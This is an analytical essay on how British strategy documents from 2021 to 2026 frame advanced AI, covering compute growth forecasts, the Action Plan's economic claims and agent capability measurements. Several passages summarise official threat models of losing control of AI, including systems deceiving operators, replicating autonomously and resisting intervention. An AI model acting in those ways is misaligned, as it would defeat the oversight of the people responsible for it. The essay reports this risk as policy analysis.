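# Advanced AI in the UK's 2025 strategy documents: the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Strategic Defence Review and the National Security Strategy

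## The three documents and the words British governments used before them

In 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government, in office since July 2024, published three strategy documents that had to take some position on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) would become. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, of 13 January, is a programme for growing the economy with AI. The Strategic Defence Review, of 2 June, deals with the armed forces, and the National Security Strategy, of 24 June, covers threats to the country at home and abroad. In February the government also renamed the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests the most capable AI models, as the AI Security Institute. Earlier Conservative governments had been writing about advanced AI since 2021, using several terms for it.

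### AGI, transformative AI and frontier AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government settled its official definition of frontier AI for an international summit in November 2023. Its discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, applied the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

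The choice of term matters in a strategy document because each term is defined by a different standard. AGI is defined by comparison with human beings, and transformative AI by its consequences, whatever the machine can do. Frontier AI is defined by comparison with other models, so some will always exist, however fast or slowly the field moves. A minister can therefore promise to prepare for frontier AI without forecasting anything. If the promise is to prepare for AGI, readers can ask when the government expects it and whether the Treasury agrees.

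Officials had their own reasons for avoiding the term AGI. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, set them out in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which drew on more than 50 experts. The experts defined AGI in different ways, so people would also disagree about whether a particular system had reached it. Many of those who thought it imminent had a commercial interest in it, and independent researchers could not inspect the models. The experts' dates for a first AGI ran from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years, while earlier surveys had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068.

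The officials' central argument was that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A future model might far surpass people at some tasks, lag behind them at others, meet no definition of AGI and still do great harm. They concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive".

This argument is persuasive where a single ability does the damage. A model that breaks into computer networks better than any person is a threat even if it can do little else. The argument is less persuasive for a government planning employment, tax or public services, where the effects depend mostly on breadth. A system that does one task well changes one trade, while a system that does most tasks changes the labour market. Avoiding the term AGI did not remove the forecast either. The same officials listed what future systems would still need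 in order to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", including better memory and planning, more autonomy and some capacity for self-improvement after release, although the best models of 2023 already met their definition. A few pages later, they wrote that most definitions of AGI would require the same list, so the relative term "frontier AI" had started to move towards the meaning of the term it was meant to replace.

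### The 2021 strategy

An earlier government had been more willing to use the term "artificial general intelligence". Boris Johnson's government published the *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", on 22 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The strategy states that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence ..." A non-aligned system is one whose goals and behaviour do not match human values and intentions.

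The sentence comes late in the *National AI Strategy*, on page 60, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". Ministers then turned to what they called risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. They promised to protect the country from bad actors and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The Office for AI, a small unit shared between two departments, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across government. Central government and the national security agencies were to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". The last of the ten actions on governance was to work with defence and leading researchers to find out how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

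The government had named the risk and had a few officials considering it. Ministers gave no date by which AGI might arrive, and no budget or deadline for either of the two actions on long-term and catastrophic risk.

### From taskforce to institute, 2023

British AI policy moved faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary under Rishi Sunak, later called "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In April 2023 Sunak and Donelan announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million. They first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large models that developers adapt to many uses, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The new name described a position in a race rather than a kind of technology, and it fitted the vocabulary that officials were preparing for the summit.

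On 26 October 2023, a week before that summit, Sunak gave a speech on AI risk and the government released the *Frontier AI* discussion paper. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the paper was its first official report on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed, and drew on sources including intelligence assessments. *Frontier AI* groups the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for example through cyber-attacks, weapons or fraud. Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it.

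The UK government described two ways humans could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult, without anyone intending harm. Or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended. Officials found early signs of the capability in 2023 models, such as coherent lying in simple deception games, but judged them insufficient for significant risk. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

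The officials were equally careful about timing. The paper describes highly autonomous agents that could perform "most economically valuable tasks better than human experts", which is close to the definition of AGI in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The officials did not use the term, and their glossary has no entry for it. They reported that several leading companies believed they might build such agents within the decade. In some surveys, machine-learning researchers put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 above 10%, but "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years.

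These are the most explicit estimates of probabilities and dates that British officials had put into print, but the government did not present them as its policy. The discussion paper opens with a notice that it is not a policy position. Annex A has the label "Not a statement of government policy". The UK government published the notes of the summit's first day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), as chair of the meeting and again said that they were not policy.

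The agreement ministers signed was vaguer. The summit met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the countries attending, including the United States and China, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It opens with AI's potential to enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity. According to the UK government's press release, the countries agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control", with "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration therefore included loss of control, but in a softened form that governments with very different views could accept. The press release's summary did not mention AGI or any date.

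Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the summit's last day. The taskforce became the institute, Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers formed the first staff. Two of the taskforce's other jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The press notice, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used the stronger verb "prevent" instead of "minimise".

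Minimising surprise is an odd aim for a public body. The aim rests on an expectation, though one without a date, that AI will advance rapidly and that some advances will catch experts out. It doesn't depend on any particular account of the danger. The institute's early tests were to cover four areas: abilities that would help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. Under loss of control, the UK government listed the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate autonomously and to adapt to attempts to intervene. Officials also wanted to track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, since that might compress a lot of progress into a short time.

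The founding paper also defines two terms that became important in 2025. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security meant the much narrower task of protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or tampering. The institute's remit covered both, but its name mentioned only safety. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and no longer uses the word "surprise".

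### Who speaks in the 2025 documents

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and the 2023 papers did not bind Starmer's ministers. The government's website now marks several of the papers as publications of the Sunak government. The institute and its staff carried on, however, and so did some of the people around it.

One of them was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative in preparing the Bletchley summit. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, commissioned him to write a plan within days of the election. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is labelled "Independent report", and Clifford wrote parts of it in the first person. He presented his view of expert opinion as his own reading, writing "My judgement is that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue".

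The government answered on the same day in a separate paper, the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In it, Starmer wrote that he was "happy to endorse it and take the recommendations forward", and a table gives the government's position on each recommendation, in most cases "Agree". The table doesn't cover Clifford's view of how fast AI will improve, and a government can accept a proposal for more supercomputers without sharing the forecast that prompted it. Starmer's foreword also differs in emphasis from Clifford's, describing AI as "already here" rather than "a future revolution on the horizon". The expectations in the Action Plan are best read as Clifford's, and the government's agreement as covering only the measures.

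The Strategic Defence Review is also the work of outsiders. Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO, led it with the retired general Sir Richard Barrons and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia, and the government accepted their recommendations. As with Clifford's recommendations, accepting them does not necessarily mean adopting the analysis behind them, but there is some evidence that ministers did so here. Three weeks after the review, the UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) listed it among the strands of work that the strategy brought together, and repeated the review's finding that Russia posed the most acute threat. This does not show whether ministers also shared the reviewers' views on AI.

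The Security Strategy has no outside author. It opens with a foreword by Starmer, uses "we" throughout, and is meant to last for the whole Parliament. It is the only one of the three that the government offered entirely as its own words, so it is the best evidence of an official position. It is probably weaker evidence than the other two of what any individual official thought, because a text that must represent the whole government tends to end up with wording that nobody objects to. The term "transformative AI" appears here once, in brackets and without a definition.

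None of the three documents is law. The Action Plan, the government's response to it and the Security Strategy are command papers, which ministers formally present to Parliament but which create no legal duties. Anything binding has to come later, through legislation, budgets or instructions to departments.

### Five questions

The documents differ in author, subject and length, so comparing them needs some fixed points:

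1. Which term do the writers use for advanced AI, and do they define it?
2. Do they make a dated claim about what AI will be able to do?
3. What is the claim conditional on?
4. Do they mention risk from the models themselves?
5. What money, duty or trigger follows?

Clifford recommended that the government expand the AI Research Resource, its AI supercomputers for researchers and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. This target is easy to confuse with a claim about AI in 2030, but it only sets a date for building computing capacity, and readers have to infer the expectation about AI behind it.

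In Annex A the UK government called it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided that their developers still had the data, computing power, funding and skills. Officials also named what could stall the approach, including a shortage of computing power or of good training data. Because these conditions were stated, someone checking the forecast later can tell whether it was wrong or its conditions were not met.

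The question about models separates misuse from loss of control because the remedies differ. A government can respond to misuse by pursuing the people responsible or restricting what users can get from a model. Loss of control could occur even when users mean well, so the government has to examine the model itself. Ministers still drew this distinction after renaming the institute. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), they cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that originated at Bletchley and was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They told MPs that risks might come from malicious actors and also "from the models themselves".

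Neither of the earlier governments set a trigger, meaning an event, named in advance, that obliges somebody to act. The 2021 strategy produced duties to assess and consider. The 2023 institute had substantial funding, and its 2024–25 funding was to continue each year to the end of the decade as long as it could show the need. But it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Officials described its tests as "an early warning system" and were working on ways for companies to respond to its findings, but they named no finding that would compel a company or a minister to respond.

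## What the AI Opportunities Action Plan expected of AI

Most of Clifford's 50 recommendations concern data centres, skills, public data and the way departments buy software. He wrote much less about what AI would be able to do. In the plan the UK government published, those expectations appear in a passage at the end of the introduction, where he justifies the spending, a passage in the last section, which covers home-grown AI, and two footnotes on computing power.

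The AI Opportunities Action Plan does not use the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "transformative AI". The nearest phrase is "AI's transformative potential", in a warning that regulation should not block the path to it. The plan uses "frontier AI" throughout without defining it, as though readers knew the term from the Bletchley summit. The only kind of AI system it defines is the agentic system, which takes an objective and then reasons, plans and acts to achieve it.

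### From computing power to national security

Clifford writes that AI systems increasingly match or surpass humans across a range of tasks, the plan's only comparison of AI with people. He adds that these systems still have many limitations, but that companies are investing heavily on the assumption that the technology will improve rapidly. Developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and he thinks a similar rate of growth is likely up to 2029.

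Clifford expects AI to be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by 2029 if progress continues at the rate of the last five years. He expects agentic systems "very soon", without giving a condition or a year. He concludes that the people and countries who decide how such systems operate, and what values they reflect, will have huge influence over everyone's lives, and that Britain therefore needs companies at the frontier.

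Independent evidence supports the link between computing power and AI models' ability. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, estimated in *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Much of the public evidence on this subject comes from Epoch AI.

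The link between better AI and a dominant place in the economy is weaker. Clifford's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which by one estimate has saved the equivalent of 400 million years of researchers' time. He invites readers to imagine similar success in other fields. But AlphaFold worked on a problem whose answer is data, and many of the economy's problems do not have answers of that kind. Epoch AI, in *AI in 2030*, expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts.

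Clifford cites no source for any of these forecasts. He gives sources for the share of women in AI jobs and the number of AI graduates in Germany, but none for the 10,000-fold figure. He also doesn't name the "experts" who on balance expect rapid progress, or cite a survey of them. His other evidence is industry investment, which shows what investors believe. They have a financial interest in the answer, a problem that the Government Office for Science had raised in 2023 about predictions of AGI.

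Clifford's 2029 forecast would be wrong only if progress kept to its earlier rate and AI still failed to dominate. He does not say how to measure that rate or recognise dominance.

### The compute figures

The plan contains two different growth rates for computing power. One is a 10,000-fold rise in five years, or about 6.3-fold each year. The other is in the footnote to Clifford's recommendation on public supercomputers, where he assumes that compute requirements grow fourfold each year. That is 1,024-fold over five years, about a tenth as much. The footnote may refer to researchers' needs rather than to the largest training runs, in which case both rates could hold, but the plan does not explain the difference.

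The footnote's rate was closer to the published estimates of the time. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), and that training Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵. That is a rise of about 170 times in three and a half years, or a little over 4 times a year. Across all models that were among the ten largest at their release, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2 times a year after 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9.

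The 10,000-fold figure probably comes from Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which examined whether power, chips, data and delays inside large computer clusters would stop the growth. Epoch AI judged that by 2030 developers could very likely train models that exceed GPT-4 (2023) in scale as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2 (2019). The Decoder gave the ratio in the title of its news report on the analysis, *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*. If Clifford took his number from there, he shortened the forecast for the second 10,000-fold rise from about seven years to five.

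A comparison that starts from GPT-2 also includes some one-time growth, because language models in 2019 were still smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds. Their training compute grew about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but Epoch AI attributed much of that to a catch-up with those systems that ended around 2020. Growth among the largest language models then slowed to about 5-fold a year.

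Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026, still has 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. It also tracks the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown much more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Small differences in annual rates become very large over the five years of Clifford's forecast:

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | What grows at this rate |
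|---|---|---|
| 6.3 times | 10,000-fold | Training compute of frontier models, according to Clifford |
| 5 times | 3,100-fold | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI |
| 4 times | 1,000-fold | Compute requirements, according to the plan's footnote |
| 2.5 times | 100-fold | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter since 2024, according to Epoch AI |
| 1.8 times | 20-fold | The AI Research Resource, if the government meets Clifford's target |

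The last row is the part the government can control. In a second footnote, Clifford explained why expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR) 20-fold would cost much less than 20 times as much as today's capacity. If hardware keeps improving, each pound spent on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) will buy 8 times as much computation by 2030, so the expanded resource would cost about 2.5 times as much (20 ÷ 8). He also assumed that the new chips would need a quarter of the power, presumably for the same amount of computation. If so, electricity use would rise fivefold.

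The assumption about prices has held up so far. Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would multiply it about 7.3 times over five years. There was almost no improvement until the middle of 2024, then performance per dollar doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the 49% rate, the expansion would cost 2.7 times as much as today's capacity, which hardly changes the case.

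Clifford presented the AIRR target as a way for Britain to "run to stand still" as AI work requires more computing power, but the target is too low for that. If requirements grow 4 times a year, as he assumed, they would rise about 1,000-fold while the AIRR grows 20-fold, leaving British researchers with about a fiftieth of their present capacity relative to need. Keeping pace would take about 125 times today's spending, even with cheaper chips. He did write "at least" 20-fold, and he expected publicly controlled compute to be the smallest part of a national supply that would come mostly from private data centres and foreign partnerships. The AIRR could still train several models a year, as he wanted, but they would be increasingly small compared with frontier models.

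### The asymmetric bet

Clifford did not rest his recommendations on the forecast alone. He admitted that no one can say with certainty what AI will look like in ten years and argued that the government should invest anyway, because the risks of doing too little "seem much greater" than the risks of doing too much. He called this "a crucial asymmetric bet". It has two choices and two states of the world, and he described three of the four outcomes:

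| | AI progress continues | AI progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain invests** | Britain has a stake in advanced AI, is a natural home for it and helps to shape science, technology and work | Britain still gains a lot from using today's systems and from its infrastructure and skilled people |
| **Britain does not invest** | Others make these decisions entirely outside Britain's borders | Clifford does not describe this outcome; presumably the state saves the money and loses some of the gains from using AI |

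If he is correct about the right-hand column, investing is better whatever happens to AI, and the case for it doesn't need the forecast. Even a minister who expected AI to stall next year should accept the plan. This may help explain why the government could agree to the measures without taking a position on the speed of progress.

The argument works for some of the recommendations and not for others. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, a hospital that had learned to use it for reading chest X-rays would keep the benefit, but a publicly backed company built to compete with the leading laboratories might be worth very little. Supercomputers would be useful whether or not AI improved, but if each pound buys 8 times more computation in 2030, the government could by then replace a machine bought in 2025 for about an eighth of its price. Clifford presented all of these as a single bet, which makes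 the risky recommendations look safer than they are.

Even the safe parts assume that current models are worth using widely. *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan somewhat quiet on risks* (2025), written for the software consultancy Scott Logic shortly after the launch, questions this. It argues that while the AI companies pursue AGI, people who simply want to do something useful are struggling with models that invent facts and reproduce biases. It expects the current generation of AI to deliver real value, but only after time spent on practical problems. The plan's evidence on this point is thin. Its claim that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time comes from interviews with business leaders. The Department for Education did test a marking tool that reached 92% accuracy, but the test covered the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds and used specially prepared material.

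Clifford's case for betting on new companies leaves out the probability that the bet succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that AI progress continues, *w* the chance that a British stake succeeds if progress continues, *V* the value of that stake and *C* its cost. If the stake is worth nothing when progress slows, the investment pays on average only when *p* × *w* × *V* is greater than *C*. Clifford argued that *p* is high and *V* is very large, and he described the top left outcome as if *w* were close to 1. If instead *p* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.1, the stake must be worth more than 12.5 times its cost. It might be, but the plan gives no total cost to check this against.

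The plan also does not discuss the possibility that AI progress continues and the systems themselves do serious harm. The terms "misuse" and "loss of control" do not appear in it. One sentence calls on the government to protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI" but does not name any. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

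Clifford could answer that he was asked to write about opportunities. Safety had its own institute, which he wanted the government to keep funding and expanding, and he asked it to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He also expected a stake in frontier AI to bring influence over its safety. That is reasonable, but a stake could also work against safety. A state that owns part of a frontier company has a financial reason to want its models released quickly, and another well-funded competitor might make every developer hurry. The plan discusses neither effect, although Clifford claimed to compare the risks of investing with the risks of not investing. His comparison covers only economic risks and the loss of influence.

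### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The phrase seems to come from economics, where a price taker is a firm too small to affect the prices at which it buys or sells. An AI taker would be a country that uses whatever systems others build, on their terms. A maker would have companies at the frontier, which he called national champions, and would gain income and a say in how the technology develops. He wrote that by the end of the decade, having such champions "may be a critical pillar of our national and economic security", a claim worded more tentatively than his 2029 forecast.

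The AI Opportunities Action Plan argued that the leading AI firms were too far ahead for private investors alone to fund a new challenger, especially in the next two or three years. It therefore proposed a new government unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest directly in companies, create joint ventures and help to start new firms. The unit could also offer sites for data centres, access to public data, help with bringing in staff from abroad and close work with the national security agencies. In return, it would secure a share of the profits and some influence over the governance of frontier AI.

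Clifford's models for the new unit were Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. MITI is famous for building up Japanese companies, while the Singaporean board mostly attracted foreign ones, and Clifford did not choose between the two approaches. He named DeepMind as a "local winner", although it has belonged to Google since 2014. If DeepMind counts as a national champion, Britain already had one at the frontier in January 2025 and did not need the unit to create one, but it had no British-owned company among the leading developers of general-purpose models.

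The cost of creating one is the main reason for doubt. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which would be about 80-fold in five years. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year, or more than 500-fold in five years. In 2024 its researchers thought that reaching the scale they considered feasible by 2030 would require developers to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

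Spending on AI has already reached a level that few states could match. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The £2 billion that the UK government has committed to expanding national compute is less than Anthropic now spends in a month. Clifford acknowledged Britain's limits, describing it as "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation".

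Clifford's partial answer was that Britain should not try to compete in every area of AI. He wanted UK Sovereign AI to identify the most important research areas and make concentrated bets in them, for example in robotics or AI for science, where Britain has talent and useful public data. This is more realistic than trying to build a British rival to OpenAI, but it gives up part of the original argument. Clifford wanted champions because whoever controls advanced AI will decide how it operates and what values it reflects. A successful British protein design company would bring in tax and jobs, but it would probably have little say over the general-purpose models that most people use.

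Britain may have a cheaper way to gain that kind of influence. Elsewhere in the plan, Clifford called the AI Safety Institute's success "a significant and growing source of international influence for the UK". The institute had tested frontier models before their release without owning any of them. Clifford did not compare the influence gained from testing models with that gained from owning them, or compare their costs.

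### The forecasts against the evidence to late 2026

Clifford's description of past growth was roughly right, though it overstated the pace a little. Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At Epoch's rate of 5 times a year, that growth would take about 5.7 years.

Clifford's expectation for the years after 2024 looks less secure. In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website listed the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times Gemini Ultra's figure from December 2023. At his rate, the largest run should have grown more than a hundredfold between those dates, and even at 4 times a year it would have grown about 45-fold.

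The same summary named a data centre as the world's largest after Epoch AI's own dashboard had replaced it, so the line about Grok 4 may be out of date too. Developers often do not disclose how they trained their models. According to *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI's researchers estimated compute from a model's test performance where they had too little information. The largest training run could therefore be larger than the largest known one.

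Developers had also changed how they improve their models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a loss of confidence in ever larger pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The returns were reportedly no longer sufficient, and many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing. OpenAI then put more effort into post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Clifford's figure, like most others, leaves out experiments.

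Physical limits may slow the growth further. About a third of the increase in compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI, in *Longest training run*, warned that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could respond by using more chips. But if the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 100-fold in five years, a 10,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest run would require a share of the supply 100 times larger. Longer runs and more efficient use of the chips could make up some of that hundredfold difference, but they seem unlikely to make up all of it by 2029.

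AI has nonetheless kept improving. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Clifford's 2029 forecast depends on continued progress, which has so far occurred, although the compute figure he gave to support the forecast now looks too high.

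The forecast about agentic systems quickly proved to be a good one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, is the best-known attempt to measure such systems. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a human expert. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

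METR first published these measurements in March 2025, two months after the Action Plan. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours, and the figure had doubled about every seven months. GPT-5, in August 2025, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the best agents had reached the limit of what the test could measure, and METR noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

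Growth has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, takes up a large share of what companies spend on compute. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so any rate from before then should be treated with some caution. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. Clifford's definition was easy to meet because it does not specify how long or how reliably an agent must work, and agents met it within months.

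METR warns against treating its numbers as an economic forecast. A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that an agent can do any two-hour job. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human testers know no more about the background than a new employee would. When its researchers tried messier tasks, or judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, agents did substantially worse. The researchers expect horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

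This evidence therefore bears more directly on the security part of Clifford's 2029 forecast than on the economic part. METR's tests include cybersecurity. Economic performance also depends on thousands of firms reorganising their work around AI, while a state can use a very capable system for cyber-attacks without waiting for them to do so.

### The growth figures and their critics

The plan's largest economic claim is that adopting AI could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030. Clifford took this figure from a report on Google's impact in the UK by the consultancy Public First. The UK government's press release on launch day instead gave a figure of up to an average of £47 billion a year. Ministers derived it from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI, if fully embraced, could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year.

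The plan does not specify whether the £400 billion is the extra output in the year 2030 or a total over several years. The UK government's later *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* cites a forecast by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Officials converted that to between £55 billion and £140 billion of additional output by 2030. If Clifford's figure also refers to a single year, it is nearly three times the top of that range. If it is a running total, it is less remarkable, since *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology*, a model by the consultancy BCG, reaches £400 billion over a decade with AI adding only 0.3 points a year.

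BCG's highest scenario, at 0.8 points, is also below the OECD's comparable one. BCG scored jobs' exposure to AI differently from the OECD, and it treated the general use of ready-made tools separately from AI built into the work of particular industries. Its results depend heavily on how much faster AI makes an individual worker, so it used several scenarios for that figure. Two careful models can differ by half a point a year without an obvious mistake in either, and neither of these supports £400 billion as a single year's gain by 2030.

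The Treasury minister Lord Livermore repeated the IMF's figure when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI's effect on growth. He said on 8 July 2025 that productivity could rise by "up to" 1.5 points a year "if we embrace it fully and safely" (Parallel Parliament, *Business*, 2025). He added that businesses in every sector had named AI as a technology that could drive efficiency, and that the government would fully fund the Action Plan. He presented the figure as a maximum rather than a forecast, and did not say how close to "fully" the country would get.

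The growth figures depend mainly on adoption. Clifford's 2029 forecast depends on AI continuing to improve, which could happen without any visible effect on British productivity. Much of a later IMF paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, covers the bottlenecks that hold back the development and spread of AI, and the policies that might remove them. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, described the response to the plan's first anniversary in January 2026 as "a predictable flurry of reassurance" and asked whether Britain was any closer to tangible economic gains.

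## What the government did with the Action Plan

Starmer's ministers responded to Clifford the same day, agreeing to 47 of his 50 recommendations. They partly agreed to two more, on a licensed collection of British media for training AI and on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. They answered his request for copyright reform only by saying that a consultation had begun. They adopted much less of his view of what AI would become.

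### The response of January 2025

The UK government did not repeat Clifford's forecast for 2029 or his argument that investing would pay off even if AI progress slowed. Starmer's foreword focuses on things AI can already do, such as helping doctors detect disease and scheduling hospital appointments. He wrote that AI would leave barely any part of society untouched in the coming years and that the race was speeding up. He did not name a year or any ability that AI would gain, and he left out Clifford's admission that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years.

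The government did keep Clifford's idea of makers and takers. Starmer predicted that some countries would export AI breakthroughs while others would have to buy them, and he wanted Britain among the exporters. This prediction is about trade and doesn't depend on a view of how fast AI will progress. Officials also wrote in the response that Britain had "a window of opportunity" to secure a stake in frontier AI, but they left out Clifford's reason for urgency, which was the lead of the existing firms.

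Ministers went further than Clifford on one subject, the regulation of frontier models. His plan names no particular danger, but they promised to consult on legislation against "the critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models". That promise, in the table beside recommendation 23, is the response's clearest statement of what the government expects from future AI.

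The government also accepted some recommendations but committed to less than Clifford had asked for. He wanted a ten-year investment commitment for computing infrastructure, and the government agreed to a ten-year "roadmap". He wanted directors with significant autonomy to allocate time on public supercomputers, and it agreed to publish plans for allocating that time. It agreed only to "scope" the centrally funded service he wanted for spreading successful pilots across the public sector.

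### The twentyfold target

Within a year ministers had described Clifford's target for 2030, a 20-fold expansion of the AIRR supercomputers, in four different ways:

| Date | What would grow 20-fold | Where |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The capacity of the AIRR | Clifford's recommendation and the table in the government's response |
| January 2025 | "Our sovereign compute capacity" | The main text of the same response |
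| July 2025 | The AIRR, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS | The UK Compute Roadmap |
| January 2026 | "UK compute capacity" | Starmer's foreword to the first annual progress report |
| January 2026 | "Public sector compute" | The main text of the same progress report |

The Action Plan uses "sovereign AI compute" to mean computing power that the public sector owns or allocates, and Clifford's main example is the AIRR. "UK compute capacity" is broader, because most people would take it to include every private data centre in the country. Only the AIRR target has a budget and a unit of measurement.

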